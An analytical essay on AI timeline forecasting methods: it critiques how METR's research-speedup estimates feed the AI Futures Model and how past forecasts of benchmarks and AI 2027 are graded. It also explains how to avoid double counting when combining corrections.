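The forecasters derived a pace multiplier of 1.7 from METR's figures, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a multiplier that high by November 2026 below 4%. He had also given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive during 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They put the chance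 that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

They used several methods to reach the new dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgement keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| AI's share of Anthropic's research tasks keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Each ECI point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
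| AI Futures Model, limited to runs with a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The forecast from research judgement assumes that the new, faster pace lasts but doesn't accelerate further, so its date doesn't depend on whether AI, a larger budget or something else caused the faster progress. Ord's reading would make the date later because it lowers the pace. The other simple extrapolations also leave out any speedup from further automation, which would make their dates too late, but they start from self-reports or a company's ratings of its own work, which may be too generous.

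The February 2027 date is the hardest to accept. Lifland and colleagues got it by discarding every simulated run that didn't match METR's estimate. In the typical remaining run, AI's research judgement had equalled a median human researcher's by September 2026. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing independently, and OpenAI's researchers credited people with the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. AI may have good judgement that researchers don't let it use, but these accounts make such runs less plausible.

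Filtering the runs in this way also ignores the uncertainty about the 1.7 multiplier. Suppose the model had been right to give a multiplier of 1.7 or more a 4% chance, and METR's findings were ten times as likely with such a multiplier as with a lower one. The findings would then raise the chance to only 29%. They would have to be 24 times as likely to raise it to 50%.

Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that their model had been wrong, which is reasonable after such a surprise. They described their search for the reason as highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. If the model was wrong about 2026 for unknown reasons, its runs for 2027 also deserve less confidence. The simpler extrapolations don't have this problem, and most of them still give dates in the second half of 2027, well before the group's earlier forecasts. The group published quickly because they thought the matter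 urgent, and they asked readers to report mistakes.

### The starting value and its growth

A trend measured over the past few months already includes the AI help researchers had during them, so a modeller who estimates a multiplier of 1.7 shouldn't make that trend 1.7 times as fast. The multiplier determines how much of today's pace comes from AI help, which is the part that will grow as AI improves.

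Suppose AI's contribution, *m* − 1, doubles every *D* months while everything else continues at a steady rate. If the multiplier today is *m*₀, the time *t* needed for *N* months of progress at today's pace satisfies

$$\frac{t + (m_0-1)\,\dfrac{D}{\ln 2}\left(2^{\,t/D}-1\right)}{m_0} = N$$

With *N* at 29.5 months, the distance to 2,000 hours at a four-month doubling time, the wait is as follows.

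| Pace multiplier today | AI's contribution doubles every 24 months | Every 12 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 27 months | 25 months | 20 months |
| 1.4 | 26 months | 23 months | 18 months |
| 1.7 | 25 months | 21 months | 16 months |

Raising the multiplier from 1.2 to 1.7 brings the date forward by two to four months, while shortening the doubling time from 24 months to six brings it forward by at least seven. The dispute between Ord's reading and METR's therefore matters less for this date than how quickly AI's contribution is growing, which we can't learn from a single measurement.

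Lifland and colleagues also ran their model with multipliers of 1.2 for May 2026 and 1.7 for November, and got later dates than with the November value alone. But those two values still imply that AI's contribution (the multiplier minus 1) doubled every 3.3 months, and another year at that rate would make progress nearly ten times as fast as without AI. If the true value in May was 1.4, the contribution doubled every seven months, and another year at that rate would give a multiplier of about 3. Nobody measured the May multiplier precisely enough to tell whether it was 1.2 or 1.4.

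A median of about 1.5 for Anthropic in October 2026, with most of the probability between 1.1 and 2.5, would be a reasonable compromise between METR's central figures and Ord's reading. The range for how fast AI's contribution is growing should be at least as wide, from doubling every few months to doubling every two years. A second METR investigation with the same access and methods, perhaps six months after the first, would narrow the growth range more than another attempt to estimate the October value.

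## Testing a model against forecasts that have already come due

Every assumption in a timeline model can look reasonable and the model can still produce late dates. One way to check is a back-test, the method Epoch AI used to compare growth curves. The modeller chooses a past date, discards everything published after it, fits the trend again and records

$$\text{error} = \text{forecast date} - \text{actual date}$$

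A positive error means the forecast was too late. The record has to include each error's sign, because errors of +12 and −12 months suggest noise, while two errors of +12 months suggest a bias toward late dates.

A test of the baseline's trend can start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model had a horizon of about an hour, so a 12-hour horizon was 3.6 doublings away. At 207 days per doubling, the trend forecasts a 12-hour horizon in March 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, so the forecast is 13 months too late.

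Some of this error may have arisen because METR changed its tasks. The enlarged suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If it raised Claude Opus 4.6's by as much, the error on the old suite would be about nine months. If Claude Opus 4.6's horizon were five hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the error would be between four and five months. The trend was too slow in all three cases, but the size of the error is uncertain.

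The modeller has to use only data and modelling choices from before the test period. With Kokotajlo's doubling time of 122 days, the same test gives an error of only three months, but he chose that figure in 2026, after seeing how fast horizons had grown in the test period. The small error therefore doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the pace.

### Benchmark forecasts that came in late

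Few timeline models are old enough to check against outcomes, so much of the record consists of people's forecasts of benchmark scores. In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt started a contest in which professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. He reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecast was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on recognising images altered to fool a model.

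The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% by June 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly high. A model reached that score three years earlier. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may have made the forecasters look more confident than they were. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, for a forecast without that limit. The 2022 result was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

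Forecasters did better the following year. Steinhardt registered his own predictions, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). The forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, so a change in the question or the year doesn't fully explain the others' improvement. At one point Hypermind's median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing techniques would already give 74.2%.

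The Forecasting Research Institute has a larger record, from 169 people it asked in 2022 for forecasts about AI, climate, weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that had come due. On four AI questions, superforecasters, who have strong records on general questions, had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts had given them 24.6%. AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad surprised both groups most. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

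These forecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

More recent expert forecasts have also looked low. In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast was about five years too late, but a commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems.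 GPT-5.2 solved five of them, three more than a score of 14% would have required. The problems also change over time, so later models may score lower.

Another survey shows how a forecast can be close in the short run and doubtful further out. In spring 2026, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes on METR's chart on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts' median date for eight hours was 2030. Their forecast for 2026 implies a doubling time of seven months, but going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of about two and a half to three years. Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent, but anyone using the 2030 date should ask what would cause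 such a slowdown.

### Forecasters who already expected fast progress

Late forecasts were less common in a 2025 survey of 421 people. Half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
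| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

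Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated benchmark progress, so the record doesn't support moving every AI forecast earlier. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. People can therefore agree on next year's scores but infer dates for a milestone that are decades apart.

The revenue forecast started too low because the survey's $4.7 billion figure was months out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even starting from $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many respondents expected would have given at most $19.2 billion. If revenue grew steadily through the year, it passed the forecast level about five months early.

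### One surprise behind many errors

A long list of late forecasts can contain very little independent evidence. Minerva, a Google language model trained on mathematical text, raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50% in mid-2022. Hypermind's forecasters, Eli Lifland in his own published forecast, and the superforecasters in the first round of the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament all failed to predict this jump, so their three errors have the same cause. The top of the superforecasters' 95% range for 2024 was 55%. Minerva came out on the day Steinhardt's question closed, so a one-day delay would have removed most of the 2022 error.

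If *n* errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information about the average error as

$$n_{\text{independent}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8. The same problem affects a timeline model that someone tests from a new starting date every month. A back-test of the baseline from March 2025 would mostly repeat the error of the test from February, because both ask about the same later models. Tests with separate forecast periods are better, but METR's series is so short that it contains only a few, and the arrival of reasoning models affects several of them.

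A back-test can't check research feedback that hardly existed during the test period. Suppose AI help made progress 5% faster in 2024. That would add 18 days of progress over the year, which is less than a tenth of a doubling at the baseline's pace. METR's error bars extend about one doubling in each direction, so a model with no feedback and one whose feedback doubles every year fit 2024 equally well, even though the dates they forecast for a late milestone can be years apart.

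Only forecasts about the feedback itself can test this part of a model. The AI Futures Model failed an early test of this kind. METR's evidence pointed to a pace multiplier that even the model's most aggressive version gave a very low probability of being reached by November 2026.

### The grading of AI 2027

AI 2027 is the best-documented forecast whose dates were too early. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated how fast events had progressed compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast. In the scenario, for example, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and $500 billion that October. The rise took about six months instead of two, which is a pace of about a third.

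Across the categories of prediction, progress ran at 58% to 66% of the forecast pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo summarised as roughly 65%. Giving each prediction equal weight raised the average to 75% and the median to 84%, but they considered this a worse measure. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule. SWE-bench Verified was far behind: the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, and the forecast was 85%.

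In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%. The increase may not mean that progress sped up. The August grading left out some older predictions about computing power and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the badly missed SWE-bench score. Research uplift also looked behind schedule mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

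The result for METR's 80% horizon depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the team published, which contained an error. Modellers should therefore save the code and its output on the day of the forecast, so that a later grader can tell whether a miss came from a wrong assumption or an error in drawing the graph.

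AI 2027 predicted faster progress than has occurred, but the delay so far is modest. At 75% of the predicted pace, progress falls four months behind the forecast over 16 months. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at this pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates are earlier than April 2030, when the baseline reaches 2,000 hours, so the fact that AI 2027's forecasts were too early is not evidence for the slower trend.

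The grading also tests the scenario more directly than it tests the model. Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had traded some plausibility for detail, and that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the team's model gave December 2028. In August he thought 2030 looked more accurate, but in November he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. These views are still forecasts, so they can't show whether his judgement or the model was more accurate.

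### Milestones and the trouble with grading early

Milestone forecasts are harder to score than benchmark forecasts because most of the milestones haven't arrived. Nobody can yet grade the median date in Bio Anchors, for example. It can also be unclear whether a milestone has arrived. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January prediction that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The author decided in the summer that the prediction had failed, but then found the case more ambiguous.

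*Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) graded two surveys of AI researchers on the same 32 milestones. Respondents to the 2016 survey had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Nine milestones came earlier than respondents to the 2022 survey had expected and none came later, which looks like strong evidence that such forecasts tend to be too late.

But in 2023, grading the 2022 survey could only reveal forecasts that were too late, because every median date was 2024 or later and no milestone could yet be overdue. If each milestone had a 10% chance of arriving by 2023, about three would have arrived. Nine did, which is still too many, but ChatGPT alone accounted for five of them, and several others had happened before the survey. A modeller can avoid this problem by fixing the grading date in advance and comparing the predicted level with the actual level on that date, as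 Lifland and Kokotajlo did.

A survey-based forecast can depend more on who answers the survey than on the calculation that follows. The economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers he knew how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in 20 years. Typical answers were 5% to 10%. If progress continued at a constant rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, and the full set of answers he collected between 2012 and 2017 implies 372 years. The same method applied to a larger survey from 2016 gives only 36 years. Restricting that survey to people with at least 20 years in their subfield raises the figure to 142 years.

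The straight line is also a problem, since 67% of the 2016 respondents said that progress was accelerating. The choice of scale matters a lot in the baseline. The horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Measured in hours, that is 0.6% of the way to 2,000 hours, and at that rate the rest would take nearly 500 years. Measured in doublings, it is 51% of the way, and the rest would take less than three years.

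### Revisions that a forecaster could have predicted

Forecasters can look for bias before a milestone arrives by checking how their forecasts have changed. Let *P*ₜ be the probability that a forecaster gives today to an automated coder before 2030. If the forecaster uses the evidence well, then

$$P_t = \mathbb{E}_t\left[P_{t+1}\right]$$

so today's probability equals the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to give next year. Someone who says 30% now but expects to say 50% after another year of ordinary progress should already say 50%.

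Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that the forecaster is reacting too slowly, or that the model has an assumption that new data keep contradicting. If each revision were independent and equally likely to go either way, five in a row would go the same way one time in 16. The size of the revisions also matters, because a sound forecaster may make many small revisions in one direction and an occasional large one in the other.

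A median date can also move later just because time passes without the milestone arriving, even if the forecast is unbiased. If a milestone has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median is always 6.6 years away, so each year that passes without it moves the date one year later. Time alone can't move the date earlier. So repeated revisions towards earlier dates are better evidence that forecasts were biased late than repeated revisions towards later dates are that they were biased early.

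Some forecasts move later just because people keep choosing dates that sound a reasonable distance away. According to Platt's law, a joke about AI forecasting, the great breakthrough is always 30 years away. Alexander found that the typical milestone date in the researcher surveys moved three years later between 2016 and 2022, half as far as it would have moved if researchers had kept placing milestones the same number of years away.

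Most large recent revisions to AI forecasts have moved the dates earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys a year apart, researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Prediction markets and compute models moved in the same direction. These shifts suggest that earlier forecasts were too late, but they are weaker evidence than three independent revisions would be, because the same advances in AI prompted all three.

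Metaculus's median date for an easier version of general AI started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years before dropping again in 2022, when Google published its PaLM language model. Alexander could find almost no reason for the rise. These swings are weaker evidence of a steady bias than repeated moves in one direction would be, since correcting for the first fall would have made the next forecast worse. They do suggest that the forecasters overreacted to news and that the range around the median should have been wider.

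Kokotajlo's forecasts have also moved both ways, as he and his colleagues had told readers to expect. By the start of 2026, his median for the automated coder was later than the date in AI 2027, but he then moved his dates earlier in April, August and November. Three moves would all go the same way one time in four by chance alone, so they are only weak evidence that he had been updating too slowly.

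This check is difficult when forecasters publish only median dates, especially if the definition of the milestone changes between updates. A better record would list, every quarter, the probability of reaching the same milestone by each of the same few dates, with the reason for each change. It would also separate changes due to new data from changes due to a new model, because a group that has repeatedly fixed biases that made its forecasts too late may still have more to find.

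## Combining the corrections without counting any of them twice

The corrections to the baseline overlap, so adding up the months from each gives a date that is too early. On its own, a four-month doubling time moves the April 2030 crossing 21 months earlier, and letting the pace double every 12 months moves it 26 months earlier. Calculating both effects at once puts the crossing in July 2027. Adding the two shifts would put it in May 2026, only three months after Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a horizon of 12 hours.

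Adding fails because each correction changes what the others are worth. A shorter doubling time leaves less of a wait for research feedback to shorten, for example. The solution is to put everything into one equation and solve it once:

$$\int_0^t p(s)\,ds \;=\; T\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{threshold}}{\text{present value}}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the distance to the threshold, in months of progress at the current pace, where *T* is the current doubling time. On the left, *p*(*s*) is the pace *s* months from now as a multiple of the current pace, so *p*(0) is 1. Progress reaches the threshold at the time *t* when the two sides are equal.

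### One acceleration, two ways to include it

A recent trend already includes the effect of AI help during the period it covers, so multiplying it by today's pace multiplier counts that help twice. Forecasters can avoid this by either fitting the trend to the period before the acceleration and applying the full multiplier, or fitting the recent trend and setting the multiplier to 1 today, so that only further growth in AI's contribution makes progress faster.

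Suppose AI help explains the whole difference between the 207-day and 122-day doubling times. The multiplier is then 207/122, or about 1.7, and both procedures give the same date.

| Doubling time | Multiplier today | Crossing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 1.7 | July 2028 | Consistent |
| 122 days | 1 | July 2028 | Consistent |
| 122 days | 1.7 | July 2027 | Counts AI help twice |
| 207 days | 1 | April 2030 | Leaves AI help out |

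These rows assume a constant multiplier. If AI's contribution also doubles every 12 months, both consistent procedures give November 2027, and the double count gives April 2027.

AI help probably explains only part of the difference between the two doubling times. Epoch AI traced the faster progress on three of its four measures to reasoning models, which would have raised the pace even if no researcher had used AI. If AI help sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in February 2026, the doubling time without it was 146 days, not 207. The first procedure would apply that 1.2 to the 207-day trend, which leaves out the contribution of reasoning models and gives July 2029, a year too late.

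The second procedure is therefore safer when the cause of an acceleration is disputed, because today's pace is the same whatever caused it. But the modeller still has to decide how fast the pace will grow, which depends on how much of it comes from AI.

The reference period matters too. Forecasters can apply METR's factor of 1.9 to a trend fitted to its comparison period (March 2024 to October 2025), provided that time horizons sped up as much as the capabilities index did, but not to a trend fitted to the past year. Kokotajlo's four-month figure dates from April 2026 and is based mostly on older models, so it overlaps with the past year by a few months at most.

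The AI Futures Project found a subtler double count in its own model and fixed it in August 2026. The model converts growth in effective compute into growth in other measures, such as the time horizon, and takes the conversion rate from observed progress. To simplify the calculation, the forecasters had assumed that effective compute was growing as fast as it would with human researchers alone, although they estimated that AI was already speeding it up.

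Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute grows by a factor of 10^1.2 a year, that it would grow tenfold a year without AI help, and that the horizon doubles three times a year. The horizon then doubles 2.5 times for each tenfold increase in effective compute. A modeller who assumes that compute grew at the human-only rate gets 3 doublings per tenfold increase instead. When the model is then run with AI help included, it produces 3.6 doublings a year, 20% more than the observed rate, and the July 2028 crossing moves five months too early.

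The modeller can easily catch this kind of error by comparing the pace of progress in the model's first few months with the observed pace, before looking at the forecast date. If the model starts out faster than the trend it was fitted to, the modeller has counted some effect twice.

Extra computing power can cause the same problem. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments when its researchers get more done. Allowing for this, he lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to under half. His formula makes software progress proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, though he says the result doesn't depend on that formula. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic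 scale, and that split alone would reduce METR's 80% to 44%.

If the share is below half, an acceleration of 1.9 gives a pace multiplier below 1.45 instead of 1.7. A model in which research compute follows the company's actual purchases should use the lower figure, because the extra experiments already raise the pace elsewhere in the model. For a forecast, whether the increase can continue matters more than whether AI deserves credit for it, which one could argue it does if the company bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive. AI labour can grow with every new model, but each additional chip requires more spending.

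### Superexponential growth and research feedback

A time horizon that grows faster and faster might do so because long tasks are getting easier relative to short ones, or because AI is speeding up research. A chart of horizons against dates shows only the product of the two effects:

$$\frac{d\ln H}{dt} \;=\; \frac{d\ln H}{d\ln E}\;\times\;\frac{d\ln E}{dt}$$

Here *H* is the horizon and *E* is effective compute. The first factor rises if each gain in effective compute lengthens the horizon by more than the last one did. The second rises if AI helps researchers increase effective compute faster. Suppose each factor has risen 1.3-fold, so the horizon's growth rate has risen 1.7-fold. A modeller who takes the 1.7 from the chart as evidence of superexponential growth, and then multiplies by a 1.7-fold research speed-up, gets a pace 2.9 times the old one instead of 1.7.

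Corrections for future growth can also be counted twice. The forecast was November 2027 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and also if the pace of growth doubles every 24 months. Applying both corrections gives June 2027. That date is right if there is separate evidence for each effect, but five months too early if both describe the same acceleration.

It is hard to get separate evidence for two causes from a single jump. Besides luck and a large training run, Todd lists two explanations for Claude Mythos's lead that would support a lasting acceleration: general skills that make long tasks easier, and AI help for Anthropic's researchers. Any part of the jump that one of them explains can't also count as evidence for the other.

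One solution is to plot horizons against effective compute instead of dates. AI help then moves models along the curve faster without changing its shape, so any remaining bend is evidence about the tasks. The AI Futures Project defines superexponential growth this way. But it also notes that effective compute can't be defined without a measure of capability, because measuring how much compute an algorithm saves requires deciding when two models are equally capable. The size of the bend may therefore depend on which benchmark the modeller picks.

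Thomas Kwa's METR note avoids double counting by leaving out superexponential growth. A modeller without good evidence on the shape of the curve can do the same in the central forecast and add superexponential growth in a separate run.

### The example with every correction

The sequence below applies the corrections to the baseline one after another. It illustrates the method and is not a forecast. The rates are round numbers, and the last step extends METR's scale to 66,000 hours, far longer than any task anyone has tested.

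| Assumptions, each added to those above | Crossing |
|---|---|
| 12-hour horizon in February 2026, doubling every 207 days | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of four months | July 2028 |
| Pace doubles every 12 months from February 2026 | July 2027 |
| Horizons on real work 33 times shorter than on benchmarks | January 2028 |

At a constant four-month doubling time, the 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work adds 20 months to the forecast. With accelerating progress, it adds only about six, because by the time the benchmark horizon reaches 2,000 hours, progress is already 2.7 times as fast as in February 2026 and still speeding up. The order of the corrections changes how many months each one adds or subtracts, but not the final date. If the gap is applied first, it adds the full 20 months, and the acceleration then subtracts 26 months instead of 12.

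A growing gap also delays the crossing less when progress accelerates. In Naam's version, the gap doubles every year, which puts the crossing in April 2032 at a constant pace and in March 2028 if the pace doubles every 12 months. If the gap instead doubles with each year's worth of progress at the February 2026 pace, the same acceleration puts the crossing in July 2028.

The assumed acceleration is the least certain part of the example, so the next table varies it for three sizes of gap. The middle column assumes that a tenfold difference between experts' and newcomers' working times explains most of the 33-fold gap.

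| Pace of progress | No gap | 3.3-fold gap | 33-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | July 2028 | February 2029 | March 2030 |
| Doubles every 24 months | November 2027 | March 2028 | August 2028 |
| Doubles every 12 months | July 2027 | September 2027 | January 2028 |
| Doubles every 6 months | March 2027 | April 2027 | June 2027 |

The bottom row is hard to believe because the horizon would have to double every 18 days by June 2027, while the largest training runs take three months or more. In August, the AI Futures Project added training time to its model, and the model's takeoffs became somewhat slower.

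The 12-month row fits METR's findings better than it might seem to. On that path, progress from February to October 2026 averages 1.27 times the February pace, well below the 1.9 that METR measured on Anthropic's index over a slightly longer period. But some of METR's acceleration came before February, and the index measures something other than the time horizon. A fast year also doesn't guarantee another one. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, according to the findings that Zvi quotes, but it wasn't confident because its understanding of them had changed several times. The January 2028 crossing is just outside that period.

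### Averaging dates or averaging rates

A modeller who gives equal weight to doubling times of 122 and 207 days can average them in two ways. With *n* doublings to go and doubling times *T*₁ and *T*₂, the results are

$$\text{average of the dates} = n\,\frac{T_1+T_2}{2}, \qquad \text{date from the average rate} = \frac{2n}{\dfrac{1}{T_1}+\dfrac{1}{T_2}}$$

For the baseline's 7.4 doublings, averaging the dates gives 3.3 years and averaging the rates gives 3.1 years. Averaging the dates always gives a later forecast unless the two doubling times are equal.

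The difference is small here but grows quickly when one rate is very slow. Suppose a modeller assigns 90% probability to the 122-day doubling time and 10% to one of 2,070 days. Averaging the dates puts the forecast 6.4 years away, while averaging the rates puts it 2.7 years away.

Whether to average the rates or the dates depends on what the weights mean. If progress will alternate between the two paces, spending half the time at each, the average rate gives the correct date. If only one pace is true and the modeller doesn't know which, the average date is the mean of the forecast. But neither hypothesis puts the crossing there, so it is better to report both dates with their probabilities.

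### Mean, median and mode

Forecasts of when a milestone will arrive usually have a long late tail, because it can't arrive before today but may take decades. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published percentiles for the arrival of the automated coder that show how long the tail can be.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
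| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early ends are within five months of one another, while the late ends are 40 years apart. A common shortcut estimates the mean by weighting the three percentiles 30%, 40% and 30%. For Lifland, this gives a mean of around 2041, more than a decade after his median. Reporting that mean as his central forecast would make his forecast look far later than it is.

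Mistaking a forecast's mode, or most likely year, for its median can make the date too early rather than too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians as late as the early 2030s, and the post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

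Scenarios written one step at a time are especially prone to underestimating the total time. Suppose a scenario has five stages, each of which will most likely take six months but takes 12 on average because some delays are long. Adding up the most likely lengths gives 30 months. But if the stage lengths are independent and follow a gamma distribution, a standard skewed curve, the most likely total is 54 months and the median is 58.

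For the example, a modeller might give the four rows of the acceleration table weights of 25%, 35%, 30% and 10%, from constant pace to fastest, and split each weight evenly between the 3.3-fold and 33-fold gaps. These invented weights give a median of March 2028, a mean of June 2028 and a 75% chance of a crossing by the end of 2028. Setting aside 10% for a plateau below the threshold leaves the median at March 2028 and lowers the chance of a crossing by the end of 2028 to about 68%. The mean is then undefined, because the crossing might never happen.

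### Stating the conditions

Many published dates are conditional on another event happening first or not happening. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project didn't make clear whether its forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of its forecasters assumed they didn't. The forecasts are now conditional on no deliberate slowdown, and in their November post Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause. If companies paused, a later arrival wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong.

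A planner who needs the overall chance of arrival by a given year has to put the condition back:

$$P(\text{by year}) = P(\text{no pause})\,P(\text{by year}\mid\text{no pause}) + P(\text{pause})\,P(\text{by year}\mid\text{pause})$$

We can treat the example's 68% probability of a crossing by the end of 2028 as conditional on no pause. If a pause has a 20% chance of happening and would cut that probability to 15%, the overall probability is about 57%.

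It makes sense to leave a pause out of the main forecast, because governments and companies can decide whether to have one. Kwa's claim about superhuman AI researchers before 2036 excludes the case where progress hits a wall, by which he means roughly that compute and staff grow more slowly from about 2030, nobody makes an architectural breakthrough, and companies find nothing new worth spending on. But planners can't choose to avoid that outcome, so the forecast should include its probability.

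Dates conditional on arrival need the same care. Suppose 70% of a model's runs reach the milestone by 2050, and the median date among those runs is 2031. The chance of arrival by 2031 is then 35%, so reporting 2031 as the overall median would give too early a date by ignoring the 30% of runs that don't arrive by 2050. Cotra's subtitle is conditional in a different way. It gives superintelligence within a year as a naive extrapolation "if acceleration compounds", and quoting the date without that condition would present her warning as a prediction.

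Forecasters also adjust a model's output for mistakes they can't identify. In August, Halstead thought his model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he lowered these to 60% and 80%. Lifland also moved his dates later, partly for unknown errors and partly because the model might understate how scarce training data could become. Three months later, the group moved its forecasts earlier in response to METR's report.

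The August adjustments may still be reasonable, but unknown errors can make a forecast too early or too late. Unless past errors have consistently run in one direction, the modeller should widen the range at both ends. If the inputs are already cautious, moving the final date later as well counts the caution twice.

### An audit table

Someone checking a timeline model can work through the table below from top to bottom. Each row covers one step and lists the errors to look for in both directions.

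| Step | Error that makes the date too late | Error that makes the date too early | Check | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Missing internal models, test ceilings, small token budgets | Contaminated tasks, undetected cheating | Compare scores across budgets and scoring rules | Enter ceiling scores as lower bounds and date all models by one rule |
| Trend | A long window across a speed-up | A short window chosen for its steepness, or a one-off jump treated as slope | Forecast later data from earlier data | Weight several curves by plausibility and past error |
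| Compute and algorithms | A cautious value for every growth rate | Past compute growth extended through a shortage | Compare inputs with current spending and power supply | Use median inputs with wide ranges that move together |
| Threshold | Full automation required when the effect comes sooner, or an upper bound used as a best guess | Benchmark hours treated as hours of real work | Give newcomers and agents the same real tasks | Define the threshold by its effect and allow for the gap once |
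| Research feedback | No feedback, or none after the automated coder | No limits from compute or harder ideas | Run the model with feedback switched off | Include labour, compute and diminishing returns |
| Present speed-up | Experiments that lose the developers AI helps most | One person's uplift used as the pace multiplier | Test whether uplift and multiplier are compatible | Give ranges for both the multiplier and its growth |
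| Combination | An old trend with only AI's part of the speed-up added | A multiplier applied to a trend that already contains it | Compare the model's first months with the observed pace | Use an old trend with every speed-up since, or a recent trend with a multiplier of 1 |
| Back-test | Repeated revisions in one direction ignored | One surprise counted as several late forecasts | Record signed errors on grading dates fixed in advance | Correct only for errors that recur in separate periods |
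| Report | The mean of a skewed forecast used as its centre | The mode, or a conditional date, presented as the median | Ask for probabilities by fixed years | Publish the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles with every condition |
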